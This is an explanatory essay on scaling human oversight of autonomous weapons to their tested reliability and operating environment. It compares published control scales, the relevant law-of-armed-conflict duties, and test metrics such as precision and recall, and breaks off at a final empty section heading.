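# Matching human oversight of autonomous weapons to tested reliability and operating environment

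## Autonomous weapons and the case for varying their supervision

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets itself after a person launches it or switches it on. Its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a target, and a match triggers an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate to uphold the law of armed conflict, uses much the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by what the user knows. Someone who fires a guided missile or flies an armed drone has picked the target, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

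Autonomous weapons do not require advanced technology. Most existing ones follow simple fixed rules, and the US military's law-of-war manual describes mines as a rudimentary form of them. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition.

In September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a similar description for lethal systems. The description is based on what a system can do, so it covers a weapon with an autonomous mode even when the crew approves every shot. It also covers a weapon whose users choose a class of target in advance but leave the weapon to choose within that class. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the group's Chair distinguished this case from one in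 which the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that in a network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third device may fire, and that the combination can change from one attack to the next. Testers must therefore first decide which combination counts as the weapon.

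### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

A warship's close-in gun is its last defence against incoming missiles. When radar picks up an object, the software checks whether its speed and path fall within set ranges, and if they do, the gun fires. The missile may be seconds away, so a sailor has no time to consider each shot. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this general kind, protecting ships, vehicles and bases. Militaries have used them for decades with little controversy. The crew controls the system by setting the rules for firing, deciding when to switch it on, and watching it so they can switch it off.

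The Dutch peace organisation PAX, in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), gives two reasons why people find such systems relatively easy to control. The user is on site and notices when conditions change, and the target profile is simple enough for the user to work out what might trigger the weapon.

A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Some existing types have an autonomous mode in which they home in on radars by their radio signal. A unit might instead send one with a camera and image-recognition software to search a town for military vehicles. It would travel away from the people who launched it and might search for an hour, over streets full of civilian traffic, for objects that vary in shape and may be half hidden.

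Even correctly identifying an object may not be enough to establish that it is a military objective. A tank is one by its nature, but a bus becomes one only through its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time but had returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Camera images can be used to identify a bus, but they usually don't show what it is being used for at the time.

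Requiring a person to approve every shot would make the gun unusable, but a rule loose enough for the gun would also let the munition search the town for targets without anyone checking what it had found.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises attacks after the weapon is activated. These labels are useful, but they do not determine how much control anyone has.

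Horowitz and Scharre borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. That person is in the loop for every shot but has no meaningful control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, likewise holds that pressing "fire" when a computer prompts it, without awareness of the situation, is not real control. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but knows the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and uses that knowledge to judge whether to fire.

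On-the-loop supervision can be just as ineffective. According to the ICRC, the supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a permanent radio link. Even then, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can undermine this supervision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that short decision times and the speed of the machine routinely turn such supervision into rubber-stamping.

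During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, attributes the errors to operators having to veto attacks quickly. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* explains that the attack goes ahead unless the operator acts, and that an operator under this time pressure suppresses doubt.

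A person who is out of the loop may still have decided much of what a weapon will do before activating it. A "fire and forget" missile cannot be recalled, but Horowitz and Scharre consider its user in effective control if the user has been trained to understand how it behaves in a given environment and what its limits are. Use limits, which restrict the target type, area, duration and number of attacks, also let people exercise control in advance. A crew that enables its gun for five minutes, over open sea, against fast low-flying objects only, has probably done more to determine what the gun will hit than an operator who approves one alert after another from a crowded screen.

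For these reasons, the level of control is a more useful concept. It describes how much a human must decide, approve or be able to stop in a given use of the weapon. Several published scales are meant to divide that range into steps.

### What the law requires of attackers

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people and states, whatever weapon they use. Three of those duties are directly relevant to autonomous weapons.

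The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects. Related rules protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Attacking a vehicle in a town often raises questions under these rules, while intercepting a missile closing on a warship rarely does.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on when and where the strike lands, but the unit that launches an autonomous munition has to weigh them without knowing which street it will hit.

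The duty to take precautions requires planners and commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm proves excessive. A ship's crew can call off an attack by switching off its gun, but nobody can recall a munition that has lost its radio link, so stopping its attack depends on the limits the unit set before launch.

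All three duties depend on someone being able to foresee roughly what an attack will do. The ICRC observes that a commander who cannot foresee the consequences of activating a weapon will struggle to comply with any of them.

### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs a stated function correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what the weapon will do in a particular use. A weapon can have high reliability and low predictability, or the reverse.

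Suppose that the munition classifies 99 in 100 vehicles correctly during tests. If all its errors occur in fog and its users know this, they can avoid most of the risk by not launching it in fog. Now suppose instead that one test vehicle in 100 was a bus, the software classified every bus as an armoured carrier, and nobody noticed the pattern. The test score is still 99 per cent, but in a town where one vehicle in five is a bus, the munition classifies only 80 in 100 vehicles correctly. Its users could not have predicted this from the test score alone.

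The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine to distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of predictability. A mine that goes off every time something of a certain weight presses on it is highly reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense that everyone knows how it works. It is unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody knows who will step on it, or when. An anti-radar loitering munition is unpredictable in the same way. It may always find and strike the right type of radar, but its user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians live nearby.

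Both properties depend on the environment and the difficulty of the task as well as on the weapon, so a weapon that behaves predictably in one place may not do so in another. ARI gives the example of a targeting algorithm trained for a different setting, whose outputs are wrong but still confident, and says operators cannot be relied on to notice in time. Limiting missions to shorter periods and smaller areas helps because it exposes the weapon to fewer surprises. Machine learning makes the problem worse because often even the developers do not know what the software has learned to respond to.

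### The argument for graduated oversight

The debate over how much human control is enough has used two rival phrases. The older comes from a November 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept those words when it revised the directive in January 2023 (Scharre 2023). The other phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from a 2013 paper on UK policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion by arguing that the law should require it over individual attacks. The two phrases are closer than their wording suggests, since Article 36 has itself treated "appropriate"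 and "human judgement" as names for the same or a similar idea, even though "appropriate levels" seems to invite variation and "meaningful" seems to set a threshold.

The case for letting control vary runs as follows:

1. People supervise weapons in order to prevent wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on persons or objects that the weapon should not have attacked, and to keep someone answerable for each attack.
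2. How likely a wrongful engagement is, and how much harm it would do, depends on the weapon's reliability at its task and on the operating environment: the civilians present, clutter, weather, jamming, communications and enemy deception.
3. These conditions differ widely between weapons, and between uses of the same weapon.
4. Close supervision costs time, attention and a communications link, and in some uses no human could act fast enough to prevent anything.
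5. The people responsible can judge the conditions well enough beforehand to tell a riskier use from a safer one.

Human control over an autonomous weapon should increase with the risk of the particular use, and may decrease where good evidence shows that the risk is low.

Few dispute that the risk from autonomous weapons varies with the setting. The research organisation CNA (2018) urged states to make the operating environment and the mission a key part of how they evaluate these weapons. The ICRC, which is critical of autonomy in weapons, accepts that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the environment. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) conclude that a single control rule for every autonomous weapon may be inadequate, because milder control might be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons confined to very limited environments.

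The claim that people can judge the risk beforehand is much weaker. Testers cannot try every situation a weapon may encounter, so any reliability figure is an estimate, and an enemy has an incentive to create the conditions that testers missed. If people misjudge the risk, a graduated scheme loosens human control in the wrong places, and an official score appears to justify it.

Another objection is that supervision serves a moral purpose, so some minimum of human control must never vary, however well the weapon performs. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) argues that how a person comes to be killed matters as well as whether they are killed, and that handing the decision to kill to a machine undermines human dignity and responsibility in any setting and with any technology. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that always operate without meaningful human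 control and to require such control over all other weapons that select and engage targets. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

A fixed minimum and a sliding scale can coexist. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that a uniform rule would work, but they also object to leaving a weapon wholly unrestrained among civilians after launch. The two camps disagree about whether evidence of good performance could ever justify going below the minimum. States have not settled this question. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that in November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

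A state that wants graduated oversight in the meantime has to build it in a particular order. It first chooses a scale of control, so that "tighter" and "looser" have fixed meanings. It then tests how reliably the weapon performs under stated conditions, grades the operating environment, and sets a level of control based on both and on the harm a failure would do. A weapon review before fielding establishes whether the state can lawfully use the weapon, and under what restrictions. Before a mission, planners rehearse it in simulation to see how the weapon is likely to behave, and during the mission people supervise the weapon at the chosen level. Afterwards they examine the weapon's record and decide whether to keep, tighten or loosen that control.

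## Choosing a scale of human control

An order to tighten control over a weapon means little until someone has defined what tighter control involves. Several published schemes offer a scale, or something close to one, but they measure different things. One grades what a person does in the moments before an attack. Another lists the limits people can set in advance, and others sort weapons by how much they do on their own. A state that picks an unsuitable measure can follow its scheme faithfully and still have too little supervision over a dangerous use.

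### Sharkey's five levels

Later authors have borrowed heavily from a scale by Noel Sharkey, who wrote ICRAC's guidelines on human control as the group's chair. Sharkey adapted it from research on how people supervise machinery. It runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a human chooses among them.
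3. A program picks the target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program picks the target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program picks the target and attacks with no human involved.

Sharkey judges each level of human control by whether it leaves room for slow, deliberate reasoning. People also reason quickly and automatically, which works well for riding a bicycle but poorly for deciding whether a target is legitimate. When they reason this way, they fill gaps in what they know with a plausible story. They may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or take a man firing a gun for an enemy because they haven't noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

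Level 1 is the ideal. The commander knows the target area at the time of the attack, notices any changes since the attack was planned, has time to weigh the target's importance against the likely harm, and can halt the attack quickly. Level 2 is acceptable only if the operator deliberates about the suggested targets, including whether any of them is lawful. Sharkey is wary of ranked lists because a hurried operator tends to accept the computer's top suggestion.

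Sharkey rejects level 3, even though it keeps a human in the loop. At that level the operator only has to approve the computer's recommendation, whereas an operator at level 2 has to compare targets. The evidence against level 3 is an experiment that M. L. Cummings reported in 2006, on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

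Sharkey rejects level 4 because of the hurried vetoes behind the Patriot shootdowns, and because an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians. Level 5 fails by definition because the weapon selects and attacks targets alone.

Sharkey therefore draws the same line, between levels 2 and 3, for every weapon in every place. By this standard, a ship's missile defence in automatic mode and a munition searching a town are both unacceptable.

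Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, objects that ICRAC's conditions describe a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. Cook takes this objection from Horowitz and Scharre, who argue that commanders have lacked full knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown stone. This is a fair criticism of the conditions' wording, but it is weaker as a defence of autonomous weapons, because a person who throws a stone has already chosen the target.

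The levels describe only the last exchange between human and machine, which is the more serious limitation for graduated oversight. A deep-seabed mine that attacks only submarines and a munition that searches a town for an hour are both at level 5, although the munition puts far more civilians at risk.

### A demanding default with listed exceptions

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's scale of human control but let the required level vary by use. They want human control to stop unlawful attacks that the weapon would otherwise carry out, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. A lower level is enough for a particular use if it still does all three.

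The default is level 1 or 2. States may go lower only for uses that they have jointly agreed to treat as exceptions, and they must write each exception as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes the use under three headings:

- What the mission is, for example whether the weapon defends or attacks, and whether planners have fixed the target in advance.
- Where the weapon will operate, above all whether civilians or civilian objects are present.
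- How the weapon works, including whether it loiters, relies on learned behaviour or operates in a swarm.

The "then" part sets the level of control. A rule for a ship's gun might be that *if* the gun protects a crewed ship against incoming missiles, and *if* the ship is on the open sea, *then* a crew member must supervise the gun and be able to override it, which is level 4.

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest two exceptions for which level 3 may be enough. One is a planned strike on a military objective whose existence and position are already known, since humans made the targeting decision during planning. The other is an attack on targets of opportunity in a highly structured setting, provided that a human confirms there are no civilians there. They would consider level 4 for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's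 MANTIS. In their view, loitering, learned decision-making and swarming always count in favour of levels 1 and 2, and level 5 is never enough.

A later version of the model narrows the level 4 exception to weapons that defend only against objects. Under that version, a sentry gun that fires on people would need a human to approve each attack, even in an area with no civilians.

The wording of level 4 also changed between the two schemes. Sharkey's operator has a limited time to veto, while Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor who can override the weapon and abort the attack, with no mention of time. A sailor facing a missile that is seconds away is in the same position under both descriptions, although the second sounds safer. The exception is justified because an object closing on a warship at missile speed is very unlikely to be civilian, so less depends on the sailor's veto.

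For the same reason, drafters should define such an exception by its target and avoid the word "defensive". Cook imagines a system that responds to an artillery attack by firing at the launchers, which may be in another country, or that fires when it detects an imminent launch. Its owner would call both uses defensive. An exception limited to munitions already in flight would not cover either use.

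A demanding default reduces military capability somewhat, though armed forces have sometimes accepted that loss. Britain's Brimstone missile originally searched for its own targets inside an area the aircrew had marked out. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missile to let a person pick the target with a laser.

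### Controls on the weapon, the environment and the user's role

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the available controls into three groups rather than ranking levels of control. Planners then combine the three groups.

Some controls act on the weapon. Its designers and users can restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the size of the effects, and they can add a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it strays outside those limits. Other controls act on the environment. A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs. The rest concern how people and the weapon interact, and include supervision, the power to intervene and the training that makes both possible.

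Boulanin and colleagues hold that, whatever the mix, the user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the specific place of use and must exercise real judgement and intent over the attack.

One group of controls can partly make up for weakness in another. When a ship faces more missiles than its crew can follow, the crew cannot supervise the system well, so the navy needs stricter limits on where the system operates and what it may fire at. Nobody can reliably keep civilians out of an inhabited town, so an attacker there has to rely more on narrow target descriptions and close supervision.

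At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC had experts work through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The exercise suggested that no single combination of controls would suit every case, and the study concludes that most uses will need controls from all three groups.

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish weapons that target people from weapons that target objects. They expect every anti-personnel use to need some human supervision or approval, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and the user can't detect that with a fence or a time limit. For weapons that target objects, they allow that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make the user certain enough that no protected person or object is at risk. Their approach can therefore permit some level 5 uses, which Sharkey rules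 out, as do Amoroso and Tamburrini.

They also limit how far one control can substitute for another. Decisions by designers, testers and reviewers come too early to replace a user's judgement about a particular attack.

The grouping works well as a checklist. It is less helpful to an officer deciding whether a ten-kilometre exclusion zone makes up for a missing radio link, because it does not specify how much of one control can compensate for the lack of another. Two competent staffs could therefore reach different answers for the same mission.

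### Time, geography and discernment

Adam Cook, a lieutenant colonel and lawyer in the US Air Force, proposes a test closer to a score, in which the lawyers and policymakers who review a weapon assess three factors.

The time factor is the longest the weapon could take to strike after the operator can no longer abort or divert the attack. For geography, reviewers consider the size and character of the area where it could strike, and open sea scores better than a few city blocks. Discernment is how carefully the weapon identifies a target before attacking. It is broader than the legal duty of distinction because it includes telling one valid military target from another and taking account of the surrounding circumstances.

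Reviewers judge the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do very well on the rest. Cook works through three cases:

- An anti-personnel landmine never switches itself off and cannot tell a soldier from a child or a goat, so it does very badly on time and discernment. It would probably fail unless its users laid it only where there were no civilians and removed it promptly.
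- The AMRAAM, a fire-and-forget air-to-air missile, flies for a few minutes at most, within about 100 kilometres of its launch, and tracks the aircraft that the pilot designated. It scores well throughout.
- The ACTUV, an unmanned vessel that the US military planned for hunting submarines, might go up to 90 days without human contact and cross huge stretches of ocean. It falls in between.

Designers can also use the test to find ways to improve a poor result. Cook suggests that the submarine hunter's operators could shrink its patrol area, narrow its list of targets or require it to check in regularly with a human.

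Cook gives no numbers, weights or pass mark. Cook concedes that states would exploit the grey area, but replies that the law of proportionality is just as vague and that lawyers are used to balancing tests. That answers the concern to some extent for a court reviewing an attack, but much less for a unit that must decide before launch.

Allowing factors to offset each other creates a further problem. Reviewers who believe that a weapon is excellent at recognising targets can let it search for longer over a busier area. But an enemy will try hardest to defeat that recognition, using decoys, and a longer search gives the enemy more chances to do so.

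### Control through the decision to attack

The most permissive of these schemes comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wrote CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The seven principles place human control mainly in the decision to begin an attack.

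The first three require a responsible chain of command, allow only humans to decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill, and forbid transferring responsibility to machines. Under the fourth, anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The fifth and sixth allow the weapon to finish the sequence on its own, and make in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision "discretionary, not mandatory". The last requires commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended and to investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants.

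The main argument against compulsory supervision is practical. An American air-dropped dispenser releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. CNAS calculates that requiring a human in the loop would take 40 operators, one per munition. The requirement might also push commanders back to unguided weapons, which would harm more civilians.

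The argument is strong for that weapon because a person has already chosen the group of vehicles. It is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets, as some of CNAS's own examples suggest. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The risk of a mistake was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS was a small loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

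Officials were in effect applying a scale of time and area when they made those choices. The seven principles refer to limits on both but do not set them, so a less cautious official could follow all seven and decide differently.

### Categories of autonomy

Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, ties control to the kind of weapon. Bell, a US Army colonel, wrote the paper as an Army War College fellow at Duke University. It divides drones into three categories and makes the controls more stringent as autonomy increases:

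- "Human-supervised" drones need explicit human authorisation for each attack. Bell prefers this arrangement and considers it the least risky.
- "Semi-autonomous" drones may attack within limits that their operators have set, while the operators keep watch. These drones need restrictive rules of engagement in digital form.
- "Fully autonomous" drones select and attack targets with no further human input. Bell wants a strong presumption against using them except under the most strictly defined conditions.

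Bell would also allow more autonomy in large-scale combat, where it is easier to tell who is fighting, and demand closer oversight in crowded cities. When a drone loses its communications, it should generally hold fire. Commanders could permit narrow exceptions for contingencies they had vetted and programmed before launch, with tight limits on area and time and a fail-safe such as returning to base.

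The category names could cause trouble because Bell roughly swaps the meanings of two terms in the US Department of Defense directive. In the directive, a "human-supervised" weapon attacks on its own while an operator can intervene, and a "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that a human has selected. Moving a drone from "semi-autonomous" to "human-supervised" would therefore tighten human control under Bell's scheme but loosen it under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also reports continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. A scheme should therefore define each step by what the human has to do, as Sharkey's levels do.

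### Autonomy, setting and tested reliability

These schemes combine three designs that people often confuse. Suppose that a unit has a loitering munition whose pilot approves each attack, and consider what would change the level of control:

- If control rises with autonomy, extra safeguards apply when the unit switches the munition to a mode in which it attacks unaided, whether over a desert or a town.
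- If control rises with the danger of the setting, supervision tightens when the unit moves the same munition, in the same mode, from the desert to the town.
- If control falls as tested reliability rises, supervision loosens after the munition does well in tests, although neither its mode nor its location has changed.

Bell's basic design scales human control to a weapon's autonomy. The 2012 version of the US directive was similar. Cook notes that it prohibited developing fully autonomous weapons unless two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved, once before development and again before fielding.

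This design is somewhat awkward because a more autonomous weapon by definition leaves people less to do during the attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it seemingly paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy control requirements, and proposes replacing the concept of control with command. The paradox is smaller than it looks, because requiring approval at a higher level, reducing the search area and shortening the mission all add control without slowing the weapon's reactions.

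Nearly every scheme, with the exception of Sharkey's fixed line, depends partly on how dangerous the setting is. This is the "where" in Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the geography in Cook's test and the environment in the SIPRI and ICRC grouping.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which comes from outside the military, recommends that developers of AI agents use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The same passage ties human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action. Killing is irreversible, so anyone following this advice would have reason to relax approval requirements for lethal attacks last.

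Among writers on weapons, Cummings comes closest to accepting oversight matched to tested reliability and operating environment. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, conducted the experiment behind Sharkey's rejection of level 3 but draws a different lesson about human fallibility. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Cummings opposes a ban but argues that any autonomous offensive weapon should be strictly certified, with rigorous tests showing that it performs better than humans would in similar circumstances. Cummings calls meaningful human control "illusory", but also says that the technology was not yet ready for changing environments.

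*Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), a law article, similarly argues that human control may become unnecessary for compliance with IHL, or even harmful to it, and that lawyers should stop assuming that more control is always better.

CNAS accepts part of the idea that human control should depend on tested reliability. It requires testing before use to show that a weapon can repeatedly do its job in realistic conditions, then leaves supervision to discretion. It does not set a rule that reduces control further with each improvement in the results. Cook also accepts part of the idea, since better discernment can make up for a longer or wider search, but does not specify what test results would prove better discernment.

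Sharkey rules out the design because none of ICRAC's conditions for human control depends on how well the weapon performs. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject it. A low error rate might help meet their fail-safe requirement, but it does not keep a person accountable or ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. Bell treats reliability as necessary for human control to work, not as a reason to reduce that control.

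Boulanin and colleagues take a middle position. They say that test results can inform the type and degree of human control, and that trials with real users can show that a planned control does not work. But they also say that engineers cannot foresee how a weapon will behave in every situation, and they insist that the user exercise judgement in each attack.

The disagreement is largely about what supervision is for. If its only purpose is to prevent mistakes, keeping a human supervisor who makes the weapon's decisions worse will lead to more deaths. If it also keeps someone answerable for each death, no test score can replace it, and some critics conclude that there must be a fixed minimum of human supervision.

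A weapon's good record may not carry over to its next mission, which matters even to someone who cares only about mistakes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood criticises the common habit in this debate of judging reliability by the weapon alone. A scheme that uses test results should therefore tie them to a stated task, setting and crew, and loosen human control only under those conditions.

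### Three weapons on two scales

The choice of scale can change how a weapon is judged, as three uses show. A ship's missile defence runs in automatic mode on the open sea while the crew watches and can switch it off. A Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radars, searches for up to two and a half hours beyond any operator's control. Cook takes this figure from Scharre's work on operational risk. An armed drone flies over a city, where its software picks out a vehicle and a remote pilot must approve the strike.

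Cook did not score these three uses, so the table applies the test's definitions to them.

| Use | Level on ICRAC's scale | Time (Cook) | Geography (Cook) | Discernment (Cook) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | 4: limited time to veto | Good: seconds | Good: open sea near the ship | Middling: matches speed and path |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | 5: no human involved | Poor: up to 2.5 hours | Poor over towns, better over sea or desert | Middling: recognises radars but not the people near them |
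| Armed drone over a city | 3: human approves | Good: pilot can refuse until launch | Poor: dense population | Depends on how carefully the pilot checks |

On ICRAC's scale, all three are unacceptable, with the drone under the most human control and the munition under the least. The ship's system comfortably passes Cook's test and probably does better on it than the drone. The munition might pass the test if used over an empty stretch of sea but fail it over a town.

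The two scales differ most on the ship's system. Sharkey judges control by the operator's state of mind, and this operator has no time to think, whereas Cook judges it by what the weapon could hit before anyone stopped it, which is very little on the open sea.

Cook's and Sharkey's scales disagree about the drone for the opposite reason. Cook's time factor gives full credit if the pilot can refuse, whether or not the pilot is paying attention. Sharkey warns that a pilot at level 3 may approve whatever the software proposes, which is known as automation bias. Boulanin and colleagues make the same point when they say that such a weapon, if its operator rubber-stamps its proposals, is an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

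Each scale leaves out something the other covers, so a workable order should record both the human's role and the limits on use. For the ship, it might read "level 4, for ten minutes, within five kilometres, against objects above a stated speed". Commanders could then tighten control by giving the human a larger role or by narrowing any of the limits, and everyone could see from the order which they had done.

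### Choosing the default level

Even with a good scale, people will want to use weapons in ways that nobody has yet assessed. The default level of human control applies to those uses, and the scheme must also specify who may depart from it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would start at level 1 or 2 and allow less human control only by international agreement. This strongly protects against a government that wants to exempt its own weapons. But states have been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN convention since 2014 and still have no binding rules. If each exception took as long, navies would wait years for permission to use defences they already rely on.

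ARI proposes that the US Congress require, by default, a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack. This would make semi-autonomous operation normal and full autonomy an exception for particular missions. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt, and operational commanders could waive the rule. A minimum time is easy to write into software and to audit afterwards. But five seconds is very little time for the deliberation that Sharkey has in mind, and the commanders who could waive the rule would be the people under the most pressure to do so.

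Bell's preference for human authorisation of each attack also works as a default for uses that nobody has considered. CNAS sets no default for supervision, so such a use could go ahead unsupervised as long as a commander had decided to attack and judged the attack lawful.

For a graduated scheme, the restrictive default is the better choice because the argument for loosening control depends on evidence, which doesn't exist for a use nobody has assessed. A single state can adopt the structure of Amoroso and Tamburrini's model without waiting for a treaty. It can start at level 2, write its exceptions as "if-then" rules, and have officials outside the operation's chain of command approve them. The default would do the most harm where a missed shot kills the crew, so a navy should have its missile-defence exception approved before the ship sails.

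## Testing how reliable the weapon is

A state that wants to supervise a weapon less closely because it is reliable needs evidence of that reliability, and before the weapon is fielded, most of that evidence comes from tests. A reliability figure applies only to a particular function under particular conditions, so testers have to specify both, and define correct performance, before the first trial. If they wait for the results, they can often choose a definition that the weapon meets.

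### What counts as a failure

A loitering munition searching a town keeps to its search area, detects an object, compares it with a target description, steers towards a match and breaks off if the match proves false. Supervision mostly concerns the choice of target, which a human would otherwise make, so testers should score that choice separately from the other functions. A munition that dives at a bus and misses may have harmed nobody, but it has still chosen the wrong target, and testers who look only at what it hit would overlook that failure.

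Failures also differ in the harm they do:

- A wrongful engagement may kill civilians or friendly troops.
- In a miss, the weapon ignores a valid target. Over a town this wastes an opportunity, but on a warship under missile attack it can kill the crew.
- In a failure to stop, it carries on after an order to abort, or beyond its limits on area or time.

Designers can often reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of another. If the munition attacks only when its software is almost certain of a match, it will attack fewer buses but also fewer tanks. A scheme therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of failure.

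Many programmes start without a usable definition of reliability. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists common problems with requirements, including that they are too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable. For example, "avoids civilian vehicles where possible" is untestable, but it could be rewritten as "selects fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees, in daylight, from below 500 metres", which testers can check by counting.

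Testers also need written rules on who decides whether a test object was a valid target and which spoiled trials they may discard. Otherwise, an official could discard a trial for a faulty camera after seeing the munition select a bus, which would inflate the weapon's reliability score.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy is the percentage of objects that the software classifies correctly. It treats an ignored tank and a targeted bus as equally bad, so two very different weapons can have the same accuracy. Suppose that two munitions each examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military and 950 civilian:

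| | Munition A | Munition B |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles marked as targets | 45 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Civilian vehicles marked as targets | 19 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Precision | 70% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 52% |

Precision is the share of marked vehicles that are military, and recall is the share of military vehicles that the software marks. Munition A finds most of the military vehicles, but three in ten of its attacks would be wrongful engagements, while Munition B attacks no civilians but misses nearly half the military vehicles. Software that never marked anything would still be 95 per cent accurate, because 95 per cent of the vehicles are not military.

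The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test strategies to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, along with others tailored to the mission. Precision falls as the share of civilian vehicles rises, so precision measured in one place may not hold in another. An overall rate can also hide a pattern, for instance if all 19 of munition A's errors involved ambulances.

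### Testing the weapon with its operator

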